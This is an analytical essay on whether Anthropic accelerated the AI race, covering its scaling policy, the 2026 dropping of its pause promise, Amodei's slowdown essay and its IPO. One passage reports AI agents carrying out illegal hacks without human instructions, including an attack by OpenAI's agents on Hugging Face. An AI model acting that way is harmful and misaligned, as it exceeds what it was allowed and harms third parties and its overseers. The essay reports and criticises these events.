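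Defenders of rapid scaling had another argument, common at OpenAI in its early years. If laboratories had waited while chips became cheaper and more plentiful, whoever finally scaled up could have done so very suddenly. Scaling earlier would make progress more gradual and give society more time to adapt. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, has written that this effect was probably real. Critics reply that buying more chips leads manufacturers to produce more, so early scaling may have increased the supply it was supposed to use up. Nvidia's growth since 2022 suggests they are right at least about recent years.

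The founders' best evidence of restraint is that they held back Claude, but this did not prevent the race. According to Hao, OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. If so, Anthropic contributed to the boom without releasing anything, because OpenAI could not know that Anthropic intended to wait.

Anthropic's effect on the race has been easier to see since it became a leading company. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI hurried to secure money from investors before Anthropic's listing and cut the prices of its cheaper models. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September 2026, after a much larger cut by OpenAI in July. Price competition brings in more users, whose payments help fund the next model, but it does not prove that models improved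 faster.

Anthropic's founders very probably sped up the arrival of large language models through their work on GPT-3, by several months to a few years. The case that Anthropic itself sped up the race is weaker for its first two years and stronger from 2024, when it began to compete for the lead. Whether the acceleration did more harm than good also depends on what the company has done for safety, including its influence on competitors.

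### The race to the top

Amodei's main answer to the critics is that a successful company can start a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a safety measure and still attracts customers and staff, other companies will feel pressure to copy it. A small institute could recommend the same measure, but it could not show that a leading laboratory can adopt it and still compete.

The clearest test is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than it could safely handle. The policy carried out Anthropic's plan, announced that March, to make commitments that outsiders could check.

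Other companies soon published similar policies. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish such policies. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an acceptable level.

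Anthropic deserves some of the credit, since it was the first large laboratory to publish such a policy. But governments were also pressing companies for commitments, and the nonprofit Christiano founded was promoting the same idea.

Such policies had some practical effect beyond publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against helping people make biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next risk level in its policy. OpenAI took a similar precaution with one of its products two months later. These measures cost money and sometimes blocked legitimate users.

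The promise to pause has not lasted as well. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its own promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, and replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion and removed it in the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. The post doesn't claim that one caused the other.

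Explaining the company's reasons, Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the world would not be safer if one company stopped while the others continued. He may well be right, but Anthropic faced competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage.

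Critics had objected from the start that the policy's name implied a laboratory should normally keep scaling and could do so responsibly. The events of 2026 support part of their case. Competition spread the less demanding measures, such as publishing a policy and testing for particular dangers, but it also weakened the most demanding one. Anthropic has influenced other companies, but considerably less than the phrase "race to the top" suggests.

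### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI was increasingly able to build its own successors, so its abilities were growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it. He also cited recent illegal hacks that AI agents had carried out without human instructions, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

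He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted American regulation of frontier models. Until that existed, he proposed that laboratories agree among themselves on a slower pace, with a government waiver from competition law.

Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. This is probably the best example of a race to the top, because the two companies were bitter rivals and the commitment could expose embarrassing problems. Altman also used the occasion to compete, telling Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" just as Anthropic was preparing to do so.

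Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It said the call for a slower pace applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected someone to be able to train soon, and not to Opus 5.5. The explanation is coherent, since Amodei had asked for coordination on the next generation of models and had not promised to stop selling the current one. OpenAI was more cautious with at least one product that month, calling off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

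The prospectus is harder to reconcile with the essay than Opus 5.5 is. Thezvi, who read it closely, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI with less and less human help. According to his summary, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its competitors if it failed to do this. So it was planning to build the kind of system that Amodei thought the industry should approach more slowly. The argument also resembles the 2023 pitch that whoever had the best models would get too far ahead for others to catch up. That prediction was wrong then, but it could be right this time if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

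Some Anthropic researchers thought an essay was not enough of a response to the danger. Jacob Coxon had resigned on 8 September, accusing AI companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed, agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of the warnings might be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' share sales.

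Amodei probably meant the essay sincerely rather than as marketing, since it helped to send AI shares down sharply just before Anthropic needed to sell its own. But apart from the outside evaluators, Anthropic made the slowdown depend on its competitors agreeing to it, and thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will not slow down alone.
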